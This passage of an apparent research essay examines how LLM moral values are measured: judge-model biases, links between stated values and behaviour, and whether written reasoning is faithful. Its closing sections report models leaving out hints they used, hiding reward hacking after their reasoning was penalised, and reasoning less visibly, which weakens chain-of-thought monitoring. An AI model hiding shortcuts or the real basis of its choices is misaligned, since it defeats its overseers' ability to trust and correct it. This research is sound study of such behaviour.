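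The problem is worse when the judge's error rates differ between the groups being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw judgements put it about 12 points behind. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates increased the false deficit to between 22 and 33 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. A correction based on separate human labels for each model got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead.

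Error rates that were the same before and after the decision could not have created the order effect in the trolley study. The invented judge would shrink any real difference to three-quarters of its size, so a reported 0.178 would mean a true difference of about 0.24. But if the judge mislabelled 20% of the deontological reasons in explanations after the decision and only 5% of those in reasoning before it, the measured gaps for two equally balanced sets of texts would be +0.15 and 0, respectively. That difference is most of the reported effect. There is no evidence that the error rates differ this much, but Samway and colleagues checked only reasoning before the decision. Human labels for a sample of the later explanations would show whether they do.

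### Why judges can agree and still be wrong

Researchers often use several judge models in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose two judges both treat the word "rights" as a sign of Stage 5. They will agree that a response saying "I have a right to keep my money" is Stage 5, and both will be wrong if the argument is purely selfish.

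Language models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Replacing an older judge with a better one may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

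Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated what a panel of judges is worth. Nine models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that the panel was worth is:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The majority vote of a nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Even when all nine judges agreed, their verdict was right only 91% of the time. If the errors of the three judges of moral stage were as correlated as the panel's (0.391), the three would be equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391), or about 1.7, independent judges.

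Using a different kind of program as a judge may not make classification much more reliable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which output a choice without words. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. Possible causes include shared training, overly literal reading and unwritten conventions the human raters followed. The data weren't enough to tell these causes apart.

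Kasat and colleagues found that models' stages were highly consistent across dilemmas, and they argue that uniform inflation of the judges' scores couldn't explain this. But a judge that put nearly all fluent moral writing at Stage 5 would produce the same consistency, and only labels from trained people can rule that out.

### Disputed labels and mixed reasons

Human coders can check whether a judge follows the scheme, but not whether the scheme is right. Samway and colleagues count "save the vulnerable" as deontological, but they label saving the weaker person so that everyone has a better chance of surviving as consequentialist. The two reasons recommend the same choice and can differ by a single clause. A rule utilitarian, who favours whichever rules have the best results, might also defend a general rule of protecting the vulnerable. Two coders with the same instructions could therefore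 agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, without establishing that "save the vulnerable" is a deontological reason.

In one of the paper's sample responses, the model chooses between two homeless people and two executives. It argues that neither group deserves priority, says a coin flip would be best, and then favours the homeless people because they may lack the resources to recover from an injury. The judge assigns four labels, all deontological, so the response scores −1. But the remark about recovery concerns a likely outcome, and counting the label "save the vulnerable" as consequentialist would raise the score to −0.68.

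How a study assigns disputed labels can change the overall category. Moving a label that makes up 5% of all reasons from one side to the other changes the gap by 0.10, and the average gap when models reasoned first was only 0.052. Researchers could publish the score under each defensible assignment of the disputed labels.

Responses that discuss reasons on both sides cause a different kind of error. In another sample, the model has to choose between an elderly woman and an elderly man. It mentions their future contributions and dependants, but has no information about either, and picks the woman because society may be inclined to put women first. The judge labels the response with future contribution and dependants, which the model mentioned but could not apply. None of the 16 labels covers the reason the model gave for its choice.

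The judge can also label a reason as its opposite. When a model had to choose between five men and five homeless people, it wrote that the group with higher social standing might be slightly preferable. The judge labelled this as saving the disadvantaged.

The stance labels that Rakshit and colleagues use would catch some of these errors. A judge could label each reason as accepted, rejected or merely mentioned, and researchers could score only the accepted ones. The response about the elderly couple would then count for neither side, which is more accurate than counting it as two consequentialist reasons.

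### Length and polish

The way a text is written may also affect how a judge model rates it. In the study of 25 models, judge models' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judge models' ratings apparently reflected mainly length, while people also considered whether the words were needed.

Moral stage scores could have the same problem. Kasat and colleagues found that responses from models with specialised reasoning training averaged 387 words, compared with 241 for general-purpose models and 198 for coding models. Stage scores were higher for texts with denser meaning (r = 0.61) and more complex syntax (r = 0.55). Measures of this kind together accounted for 68% of the variation in average stage, compared with 27% for model size alone.

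A more sophisticated argument may need longer sentences, so these correlations don't prove that the judges were biased. A direct test would be to write one argument in both plain and polished prose and see whether the assigned stage changes. Human coders should label both versions too, since people may also mistake good writing for good reasoning.

### Is free text too error-prone to use?

Song and colleagues think that labelling open-ended responses produces too many errors for a valid profile, so they measured the probability of fixed replies instead. They cite *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which tested labels from two existing datasets, ValueNet and FULCRA. For each of 20 texts per dataset, 40 people indicated whether they would say or do the same. They also filled in a values questionnaire. A label passed if people who scored higher on the labelled value were more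 likely to endorse the text. Only one of the 20 labels passed for ValueNet, and two of the 20 for FULCRA.

This result is harsh, but the test measures who likes a text rather than which reasons the text contains. One reply in *Value Portrait* advises a lonely person to reconnect with family and old friends. People who found it similar to their own thinking tended to score higher on achievement (0.49) and lower on benevolence (−0.34). A coder who labelled the reply as benevolent would fail the test, even though the label suits the words, which are what justification scoring classifies. The test is also statistically weak, because if a label's true correlation were 0.30, a sample of 40 people would miss it about half the time.

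The evidence is better on whether judge models and people agree when they rate free text. In the study of 25 models, 151 people and three judge models rated responses for five general traits, such as caution and boldness. The correlation between people's and judges' scores for each model averaged 0.51, ranging from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for caution. These traits were not moral categories, but the result suggests that judges can detect real differences between models, though imprecisely. Averaging over many responses reduces random error but not bias that affects all of them.

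This matters most when a model is close to the midpoint. If the invented judge classified 30% of a model's reasons as consequentialist, the corrected share would be 13%, and the model would still count as deontological. A share of 55% would be corrected to 47%, and the model would change category.

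## Which better predicts what a model does?

If a model is labelled consequentialist when its answers are scored and deontological when its justifications are scored, the more useful label is the one that better predicts what the model does when nobody is testing its values. So far, ratings on general questionnaires have predicted behaviour poorly, while questions about one specific behaviour have sometimes done better. There is less evidence on written justifications, because the studies that score them mostly compare them with a decision or advice in the same response.

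### What a fair comparison needs

The model should take the moral test in one conversation and do the task that measures its behaviour in a new one, because test answers that remain in the conversation can influence the behaviour they are supposed to predict. So the link Samway and colleagues found between models' reasons and choices is weak evidence about later behaviour.

The task also shouldn't look like a test of values. If researchers define ten values in a prompt and then ask for advice, they may learn only how a model responds to prompts that mention values.

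Finally, researchers need both scores from the same models. Suppose answers correlate with advice at 0.2 in one study, and reasons correlate with advice at 0.4 in another. Reasons might be the better predictor, or the second study might have used more varied models or a more predictable behaviour.

None of the studies below meets all three conditions.

### Questionnaire scores and everyday advice

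Jung and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model's answers predict what it does. They gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and asked them for advice on 227 everyday dilemmas. In one, an employee wonders whether to tell some colleagues about an event their boss deliberately left them out of. The dilemmas about care, fairness and loyalty came from the existing DailyDilemmas dataset, and the researchers adapted those about authority and purity from Reddit posts.

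Each dilemma had one action marked as supporting or opposing a moral foundation. Keeping quiet about the event, for example, supports authority. GPT-4o, which wasn't one of the tested models, classified each piece of advice as favouring the action, opposing it or ambiguous. Its labels matched human labels for 88 of 100 sampled responses. A model's advice score for authority is the share of authority dilemmas in which its advice supported authority.

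Models that rated authority higher on the questionnaire did not reliably tell people to respect authority more often. Jung and colleagues found rank correlations between the two that were negative or only weakly positive.

These correlations are very uncertain because they come from only 16 models. A seventeenth, Centaur, did not follow the instructions for the advice task well enough to be included. With 16 models, an observed correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.42 to 0.57. The models also come from only five families, and models in the same family tend to be similar, so the sample contains less information than 16 independent models would. The results are evidence against a very strong relationship, but they can't rule out correlations of 0.2 or 0.3, which are common in research on people.

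There was also little variation in the advice to predict. These are the advice scores for 12 of the models:

| Foundation | Number of dilemmas | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 60 | 0.23 | 0.34 | About 7 |
| Purity | 44 | 0.39 | 0.57 | About 8 |
| Fairness | 43 | 0.59 | 0.71 | About 5 |
| Loyalty | 43 | 0.32 | 0.45 | About 6 |
| Care | 37 | 0.44 | 0.64 | About 7 |

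The highest- and lowest-scoring of the twelve models differ by five to eight dilemmas. Replacing a few dilemmas could therefore reorder the models, and their order would be hard to predict even with a good questionnaire.

Hedging makes the advice scores harder to interpret, because ambiguous advice counts as not supporting the foundation. Suppose one model supports authority in 15 of the 60 dilemmas and opposes it in 45, while another supports it in 15, opposes it in 5 and hedges in 40. Both score 0.25, although only the first regularly advises people to defy authority.

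Some of the labels also conflict with the questionnaire. In one care dilemma, a pet dog has seriously injured a child, and the researchers count sparing the dog as opposing care. But one of the questionnaire's care items asks how bad it is to hurt a defenceless animal. A model that strongly agreed with that item and recommended sparing the dog would be consistent, yet it would gain care points on the questionnaire and lose them in the advice task. The researchers also count reporting an underperforming colleague as the loyal choice, presumably because it helps the team, though many people would call it disloyal.

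Jung and colleagues found moderate to strong negative correlations between models' scores on sexism and racism questionnaires and their behaviour. To test for racist behaviour, they had models recommend neighbourhoods to users who said they were white or Black. Larger models tended to score as less racist on the questionnaire than smaller ones in the same family, but they recommended less prosperous neighbourhoods to Black users more consistently.

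Differences in knowledge may explain part of this. A small model that picks from a list without information about the neighbourhoods can't steer anyone to a poorer one. Gemma 3 1B showed almost no gap between white and Black users (0.01 on the researchers' index), compared with 2.37 for Gemma 3 27B. Moral tests could have the same problem, because a model may need some ability before a value can affect its behaviour.

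### Stated values and chosen actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared seven models' ratings of 56 values with the actions the models chose. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to make 132 scenarios, such as health in Nigeria. In one task, a model rated its agreement with each value in each scenario. In another, it chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. For social power, for instance, the action expressing the value was deciding which healthcare provider one's family will visit and making sure everyone complies.

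The F1 score for the match between a model's ratings and its choices ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini's rating and choice conflicted in only 1,144 of the 7,392 combinations of value and scenario (15.5%), even though its F1 score seems low.

The two figures are compatible because Shen and colleagues coded rejecting a value as the positive class, and GPT-4o mini rejected values much less often than it endorsed them. If we pool all the combinations, an F1 of 0.564 with 1,144 conflicts implies about 740 matching rejections and 5,500 matching endorsements, which F1 leaves out. A model that endorsed every value and always chose the corresponding action would never contradict itself, but this F1 would not reflect its consistency because it would have no matching rejections.

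The match also varied by country. GPT-4o mini's F1 was 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines, while Llama 3.3 70B's was 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda. A value profile from American scenarios may therefore predict the same model's choices less accurately in scenarios set elsewhere.

This study is weaker evidence about behaviour than the advice task because it effectively compares two parts of a values test. The model still picks from a list, and each option is written only to express or reject a value.

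Choices in more detailed dilemmas may predict behaviour better than ratings do. In a 2025 evaluation called LitmusValues, Chiu and colleagues ranked models' values by the choices the models made in AIRiskDilemmas, a dataset the team created. They reported that these rankings helped predict risky behaviour elsewhere, including on a separate test of how models respond to harmful requests.

This is the most encouraging result for answer scoring, but it covers a narrow range of behaviour. The dilemmas are about risks from AI systems, so they closely resemble the behaviour being predicted. A ranking that helps predict whether a model will assist with something dangerous might not help predict its advice about a family quarrel. The rankings also come from forced choices, and Mahajan and colleagues found that adding neutral options could change them considerably.

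### From written reasoning to advice

Rakshit and colleagues measured ratings, written reasoning and advice in the same four models. They assembled 4,941 scenarios in which someone wants advice, and rewrote them to remove explicit mentions of values. For each scenario, a model rated whether the advice should encourage each of the ten Schwartz values, discourage it or stay neutral. The model also wrote advice both directly and after four steps of reasoning. A judge model then labelled the values in the reasoning and the advice.

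To compare the ratings with the advice, the researchers calculated F1 for each of the three labels and averaged the results. They tested GPT-4o on the full dataset and compared all four models on 500 scenarios:

| Model | Advice without reasoning | Advice after reasoning | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
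| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

In every model, the ratings matched the advice better than chance. Reasoning before the advice weakened the match in three models and strengthened it in Gemini 3 Flash.

Average F1 gives each of the three labels equal weight, so it can be 0.45 even when far more than 45% of the labels match. Suppose a model always rates benevolence as something to encourage, and its advice encourages benevolence in 90 of 100 scenarios and is neutral in the other ten. The labels match 90% of the time, but F1 is 0.95 for "encourage" and 0 for the other two labels, so the average is 0.32, which is close to chance. This may be why GPT-4o scored near chance on benevolence and self-direction, two values it endorsed very often.

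Reasoning also had little effect. If "encourage" is scored as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "discourage" as −1, the ratings and advice for ten values can differ by up to 20 points in each scenario. Across all 4,941 scenarios, GPT-4o's ratings and advice differed by an average of about 3.4 points without reasoning and 3.6 points with it.

Rakshit and colleagues call this pattern "pseudo-deliberation", meaning that the reasoning looks principled but doesn't bring the advice into line with the stated values. Another possibility is that the ratings match the direct advice better because the model produced both without reasoning. The researchers describe no reasoning step for the ratings. If they added one, the ratings might match the advice that follows reasoning.

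Rakshit and colleagues used different measures for the link between reasoning and advice. Survival is the share of scenarios in which the advice expresses a value, out of those in which the reasoning mentions it. In GPT-4o, survival was relatively high for security and universalism. It was low for stimulation, power and achievement, which the model often mentioned in its reasoning but left out of its advice. Emergence is the same share for scenarios in which the reasoning doesn't mention the value. It was low for most values but higher for self-direction and security.

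Survival can be high even when the reasoning is no help in predicting the advice. In the invented figures below, survival is much higher for security than for power:

| Value | In the advice when the reasoning mentions it | In the advice when the reasoning does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 80% | 75% |
| Power | 30% | 1% |

Reading the reasoning would hardly help predict whether the advice promotes security, because the advice usually does so anyway. It would help much more for power, since advice about power hardly ever appears without reasoning about power. GPT-4o's real results may partly fit this pattern, because both survival and emergence were relatively high for security.

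Survival also doesn't measure whether the reasoning and the advice agree. If the reasoning favored putting security first but the advice was to forget about it, security would still count as surviving. Conversely, if the reasoning rejects a chance to gain status and the advice then leaves status out, this counts as suppression, even though the advice follows the reasoning.

We can't compare survival with the F1 of 0.45 to decide whether reasons or ratings predict better, because survival depends on whether a value appears, F1 depends on whether the advice encourages or discourages it, and the two have different chance levels. The reasoning also has an advantage because it is in the same response as the advice. The prompts for advice also defined the ten values, so they weren't ordinary requests for help.

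Rakshit and colleagues could make a better comparison with their existing labels by calculating F1 between the reasoning and the advice, as they did between the ratings and the advice. To remove the reasoning's advantage, they could take the reasoning and the advice from different conversations.

### Questions about a specific behaviour

General questionnaires may predict poorly because they ask about broad tendencies. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a broad personality questionnaire with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. According to this theory, people's intentions best predict their behaviour when the questions name a particular action and situation. For example, a broad question is about being a cautious person, while a specific one is about intending to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game.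 In people, broad traits rarely correlate with specific behaviour above 0.20, while specific intentions correlate with it at about 0.47 on average.

The researchers tested 11 models on four behaviours: adjusting their stated confidence honestly, yielding to group pressure (sycophancy), taking risks in a card game and making biased associations. Each model did each task under 54 combinations of settings, which varied the instructions and the amount of randomness. The questions also presented one of two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. The table gives the average correlation between a model's behaviour and its stated intention or, for honesty, its stated attitude. The last column gives the correlation between the model's behaviour in the two kinds of conversation.

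| Behaviour | Questions and task in one conversation | Questions and task in separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the correlations for honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking averaged 0.40, similar to the results for people. The best correlations for broad personality traits on these tasks were only 0.06 to 0.07.

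Separating the conversations removed the link for sycophancy entirely. The models' answers about sycophancy remained fairly consistent (0.59), but their behaviour did not. Kocielnik and colleagues explain that models tend to adopt a policy after answering questions about it, without being told to. The questionnaire thus changed the behaviour it was meant to predict. If the researchers had only asked the questions and tested the behaviour in the same conversation, they would have concluded that stated intentions predict sycophancy quite well.

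Honesty remained much more predictable, so questions about a specific behaviour can sometimes predict it in a new conversation. But with the tasks pooled for each model, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation across conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

Models' answers also predicted their implicit bias, but in reverse. When a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, its associations tended to be more stereotyped.

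These correlations describe how one model changes from one setting to another, whereas a moral category is supposed to describe how models differ from each other. A model might become more honest whenever its answers favour honesty and still be less honest on average than another model that gives the same answers. The correlation of 0.53 for honesty therefore does not contradict the weak correlations that Jung and colleagues found across models.

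Giving the models personas did not restore the link between their answers and their behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues had each model answer as 30 different characters, which generally made its answers more consistent between conversations. But if a model's answers had not predicted its behaviour across conversations without personas, they still did not with them, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Song and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between ratings and replies when models played personas.

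### A questionnaire written for language models

Perhaps questionnaires fail because psychologists wrote them for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests this with 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers formed five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

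The models then responded five times to each of 20 ordinary prompts, and people rated a sample of the responses for the same traits. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and people's ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). A moderate average correlation is therefore unlikely, even with questions designed for language models.

For example, two models' descriptions of their own guardedness, or caution, differed sharply from people's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it far above average.

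The question format also mattered. Some items were general statements to rate, while others described a scenario with four possible responses. Both formats covered the same tendencies, but their rankings of the models were unrelated (average correlation −0.07), so the questionnaire has little chance of predicting behaviour in a different task.

The choice of rater can also make a questionnaire seem more predictive than it is. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings of the responses but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. Jung et al. and Rakshit et al. both used judge models to score advice. That task is more concrete than rating responsiveness, but comparing the judge models' scores with human labels for each tested model would show whether the same bias affects their results.

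A gap between a model's answers and its behaviour could be serious. For example, a model might answer that attacking someone's computer is harmful, yet carry out such an attack during a task.

### How unreliable measures hide prediction

A weak correlation doesn't always mean a weak relationship. If a test score or a measure of behaviour is unreliable, random error makes the correlation smaller. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect in 1904:

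observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the behaviour measure)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences, so it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a moral score and later behaviour have a true correlation of 0.6. If the score has a reliability of 0.5 and the behaviour measure has a reliability of 0.8, the expected correlation is:

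0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.38

Researchers would need about 20 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, but about 52 to detect one of 0.38. In a study of 16 models, a correlation of 0.38 would not be statistically significant.

Some of the questionnaire scores seem unreliable. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, between 40% and 72% of responses stayed the same, depending on the model. The correlations with advice would probably have been somewhat different with better measures, but we can't put these percentages into the formula because they are not reliabilities in Spearman's sense.

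If researchers know both reliabilities, they can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation. The 25-model study did this:

| Trait | Correlation with people's ratings | After correcting for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Unreliable measurement could be hiding a strong relationship for verbosity, although the uncorrected correlation has a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.70. But it can't explain the result for guardedness. Reliability was 0.62 for people's ratings of guardedness and about 0.94 for the questionnaire, so a true correlation of 0.6 would have appeared as about 0.46, well above the confidence interval's upper end of 0.16.

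Unreliability can also decide which kind of scoring seems to predict better. Suppose answers and reasons both have a true correlation of 0.5 with behaviour, and the behaviour measure has a reliability of 0.6. If the answer score has a reliability of 0.8 and the reason score has a reliability of 0.4, their observed correlations will be:

- Answers: 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.35
- Reasons: 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.24

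Answers could look like the better predictor just because the researchers measured them more precisely than the reasons. Reasons could have the same advantage if the answer options came in one fixed order and the researchers classified the reasons carefully.

Someone choosing between models today should still use the uncorrected figures, because they have to work with the scores as they are. The corrected figures indicate how much they could gain from a longer test, more varied wording or a better judge.

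### Comparing answers and reasons directly

Researchers could use their existing methods to compare fairly how well the two scores predict what a model does. In one set of conversations, each model would choose between options in moral dilemmas and explain its reasons, and researchers would score the choices and the reasons separately. In new conversations, simulated users would ask for help with ordinary problems that involve the same conflicts but don't mention values. Human coders who had not seen the scores would then label what the model recommended. Repeating every part would show how reliable the scores and labels are.

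The main obstacle is the small number of models. In the 25-model study, the difference between correlations of 0.53 and 0.18 was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). If answers correlated with behaviour at 0.3 and reasons at 0.2, researchers would need roughly 300 models for the difference to be significant, assuming otherwise similar conditions.

Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing cases within one model. They could match each of 500 dilemmas to a request for advice, then check whether the model's choice or its reason more often predicted its advice. Users of that model would learn which kind of evidence to rely on, but not whether the label "consequentialist" distinguishes one model from another.

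The most informative cases would be those where the choice and the reason predict different behavior. Suppose a model saves five people instead of one because every person has an equal claim to rescue. Later, a user asks how to allocate a small supply of medicine that could cure either five patients with a mild form of a disease or one with a severe form. We would expect the model to recommend treating the five based on its earlier choice, but we might expect it to recommend a lottery that gives all six patients an equal chance of treatment based on its reason.

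## Why do answers and justifications come apart?

At least five explanations could account for a gap between a model's answers and its justifications, and they make different predictions. For example, if a model chooses to save five people and says it did so because everyone has an equal claim to rescue, the choice and the justification may be coherent. But the justification may also have played no part in producing the choice, or a judge model may have mislabelled it.

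| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A principle doesn't settle the verdict | The written reason supports the chosen option, even if the two get different labels | Change the fact that the reason depends on, and see whether the choice changes |
| The model writes the reason to fit the answer | The text leaves out things that swayed the answer, and editing the text doesn't change the answer | Plant a hint, or replace the reasoning |
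| Training rewards certain wording | Training changes the reasons more than the choices, or in a different direction | Compare a model before and after training |
| The model recognises a values test | Answers move towards approved values when the test is obvious | Disguise the test |
| Measurement error | The gap shrinks as measurement improves | Repeat the questions and check the labels |

### One principle, two verdicts

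*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who must decide whether to break a patient's confidence to prevent harm. Suppose the patient has said that he plans to injure his brother.

| Kind of reason | For warning the brother | For keeping the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | A warning may prevent a serious injury | Patients who can't trust doctors will stop admitting such plans, and more people will get hurt |
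| Duty | Doctors must protect people in danger | The doctor promised confidentiality |
| Character | A courageous doctor would speak up | A trustworthy doctor would stay silent |

Each kind of reason can support either option, and someone who favours warning the brother can cite all three. So we should expect even a coherent agent's choices and reasons to get different labels sometimes.

A specific reason is more restrictive than the moral category it belongs to. If a model recommends a warning because the injury would be serious, it should recommend one less often when the patient only plans to insult his brother. If it recommends a warning just as often in both cases, the seriousness of the injury was probably not why it recommended one in the first case.

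Huang and colleagues measured how much models mix moral theories. GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B each reasoned through about 1,200 scenarios in four steps, and a judge model divided 100 points among five theories at each step. The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16% to 18% of responses.

These changes are less dramatic than they sound. If the leading theory were chosen at random at each step, it would change 80% of the time. The leading theory at a given step also averaged fewer than 30 of the 100 points, so a small shift in emphasis could put another theory ahead.

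It is unclear whether the mixing is careful deliberation or confusion. Huang and colleagues asked people whether a sample of the changes were logically justified, and they said yes in 94% of 90 judgements. The judge model apparently rated most changes as unjustified. Llama's responses averaged 0.191 on a scale where 1 means every change is justified, but the 17.7% of responses without any change scored 1 automatically, so the rest must have averaged only about 0.02.

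Sticking to one theory did not make the models' judgements more accurate. In a separate experiment, six OpenAI models using structured reasoning matched the reference answers 60.8% of the time when they could use any theory and 53.4% when they had to use only one. The second figure is an average over all five theories, including one that the models rarely used by choice, so some of the drop may come from unsuitable theories. However, responses that changed theory often were 1.29 times as susceptible to attempts to argue the model out of its verdict, which suggests that models sometimes mix theories when their choices are weakly supported.

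### Planting a hint

If a model writes its reasons to fit an answer, the reasons can leave out whatever determined that answer. An explanation written after the decision can't have influenced it, but whether reasoning written beforehand did is disputed. Researchers test this by adding something likely to sway the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it, almost never mentioning the pattern. In another test, their answers followed social stereotypes while their explanations cited other details. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* uses this work to question whether a model's moral language reveals how it decides.

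Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that when the models used the hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. When the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% and 19%.

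These results show that written reasoning can omit something that influenced the answer. The rest of the reasoning may still have contributed, since it might have narrowed the options to two before a hint affected the choice between them. The questions also had correct answers, which a moral dilemma may not have.

Researchers could test this on moral questions by reversing the order of the options. Some models' choices depend on that order, and "this option came first" is not among the 16 reasons that Samway and colleagues gave their judge. A model that picks whichever group comes first might cite equality in one order and the number of lives in the other. It could give a sensible-sounding reason each time without mentioning that the order determined its choice.

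### Replacing the reasoning

A more direct test is to change a model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting models' reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The effect on answers varied greatly between tasks, and larger models' answers generally depended less on the written reasoning.

Chiu and colleagues ran a test of this kind for *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of 1,000 moral scenarios. They took 30 cases with two possible actions and had experts write arguments of about 500 words for each action. They recorded which action three models chose after their own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument for either the same action or the other one.

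The models changed their choices 81% to 92% of the time when given an argument for the other action, but only 1% to 10% of the time when given an argument for the same action. The third model is a version of Qwen 30B in the text but GPT-5 mini in the table, so it's unclear which model produced one of the three sets of results.

Chiu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is probably faithful. The experiment shows that text in the reasoning's position can have a large effect on a moral choice, but not that a model's own reasoning normally does. A model might choose an answer from the dilemma alone, write an argument for it, and still follow a different argument when someone inserts one.

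The experts' arguments also supported a particular action, so a model could have followed the conclusion and ignored the reasons. Researchers could test the effect of the reasons alone by removing any mention of which action is right. For example, they could insert a passage about why everyone deserves an equal chance of rescue, then ask the model to choose between saving the larger group and holding a lottery. If the model chose the lottery more often after reading the passage, the principle itself would have influenced the choice.

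*MoReBench* offers a second, weaker piece of evidence for faithfulness. It scored models' private reasoning and final responses against criteria written by moral philosophers, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.47. A model that writes well about ethics could score high on both even if its reasoning never affected its decisions.

### What incomplete reasoning can tell us

Reasoning doesn't have to be complete to be informative. Suppose a hint sways half of a model's answers. The model mentions the hint in 25% of those cases and never mentions it otherwise. If the reasoning mentions the hint, we know that it swayed the answer. If it doesn't, the probability that the hint swayed the answer falls only from 50% to 43%:

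(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 0.43

If a model's reasoning mentions a factor, that can be strong evidence that the factor affected its answer, even when leaving it out is only weak evidence that it didn't. For example, if the reasoning never refers to the number of lives, we shouldn't assume that the number had no effect.

A model's moral reason usually reveals less about how it chose its answer than an admission that it used a hint. Training does little to encourage models to claim falsely that they copied an answer, but it may encourage them to mention dignity and rights whether or not these affect the decision. A reason is more informative if the model gives it only when it chooses a particular option.

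Choices are also more closely linked to reasons written before them than to explanations written afterward. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier reasoning is more faithful, though they can't establish causation. A model may pick an answer because it sounds consistent with what it has just written, but that text would still be affecting the choice.

Models may not need written reasoning to answer moral dilemmas. Choosing to save five people instead of one takes no calculation, whereas a long calculation is hard to do without writing down the steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and to control what that reasoning contains, both of which could make it less reliable. The researchers found that models that predict text better can do more without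 written reasoning, and that some kinds of training can increase a model's control over what it writes. They consider these measures imperfect but expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers think OpenAI's recent model Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. The relationship that Samway and colleagues found in models from 2023 to early 2025 may therefore be weaker in models like Astra.

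### What training rewards

Training can also make what a model writes differ from what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means earning a reward without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that passes a test but doesn't solve the problem.

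*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts appeared 26% more often in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but apparently in fewer words, so the 61% fall doesn't mean that it openly discussed 61% fewer of them. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number with some mention in the reasoning would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number without any would have risen from 11 to 46.

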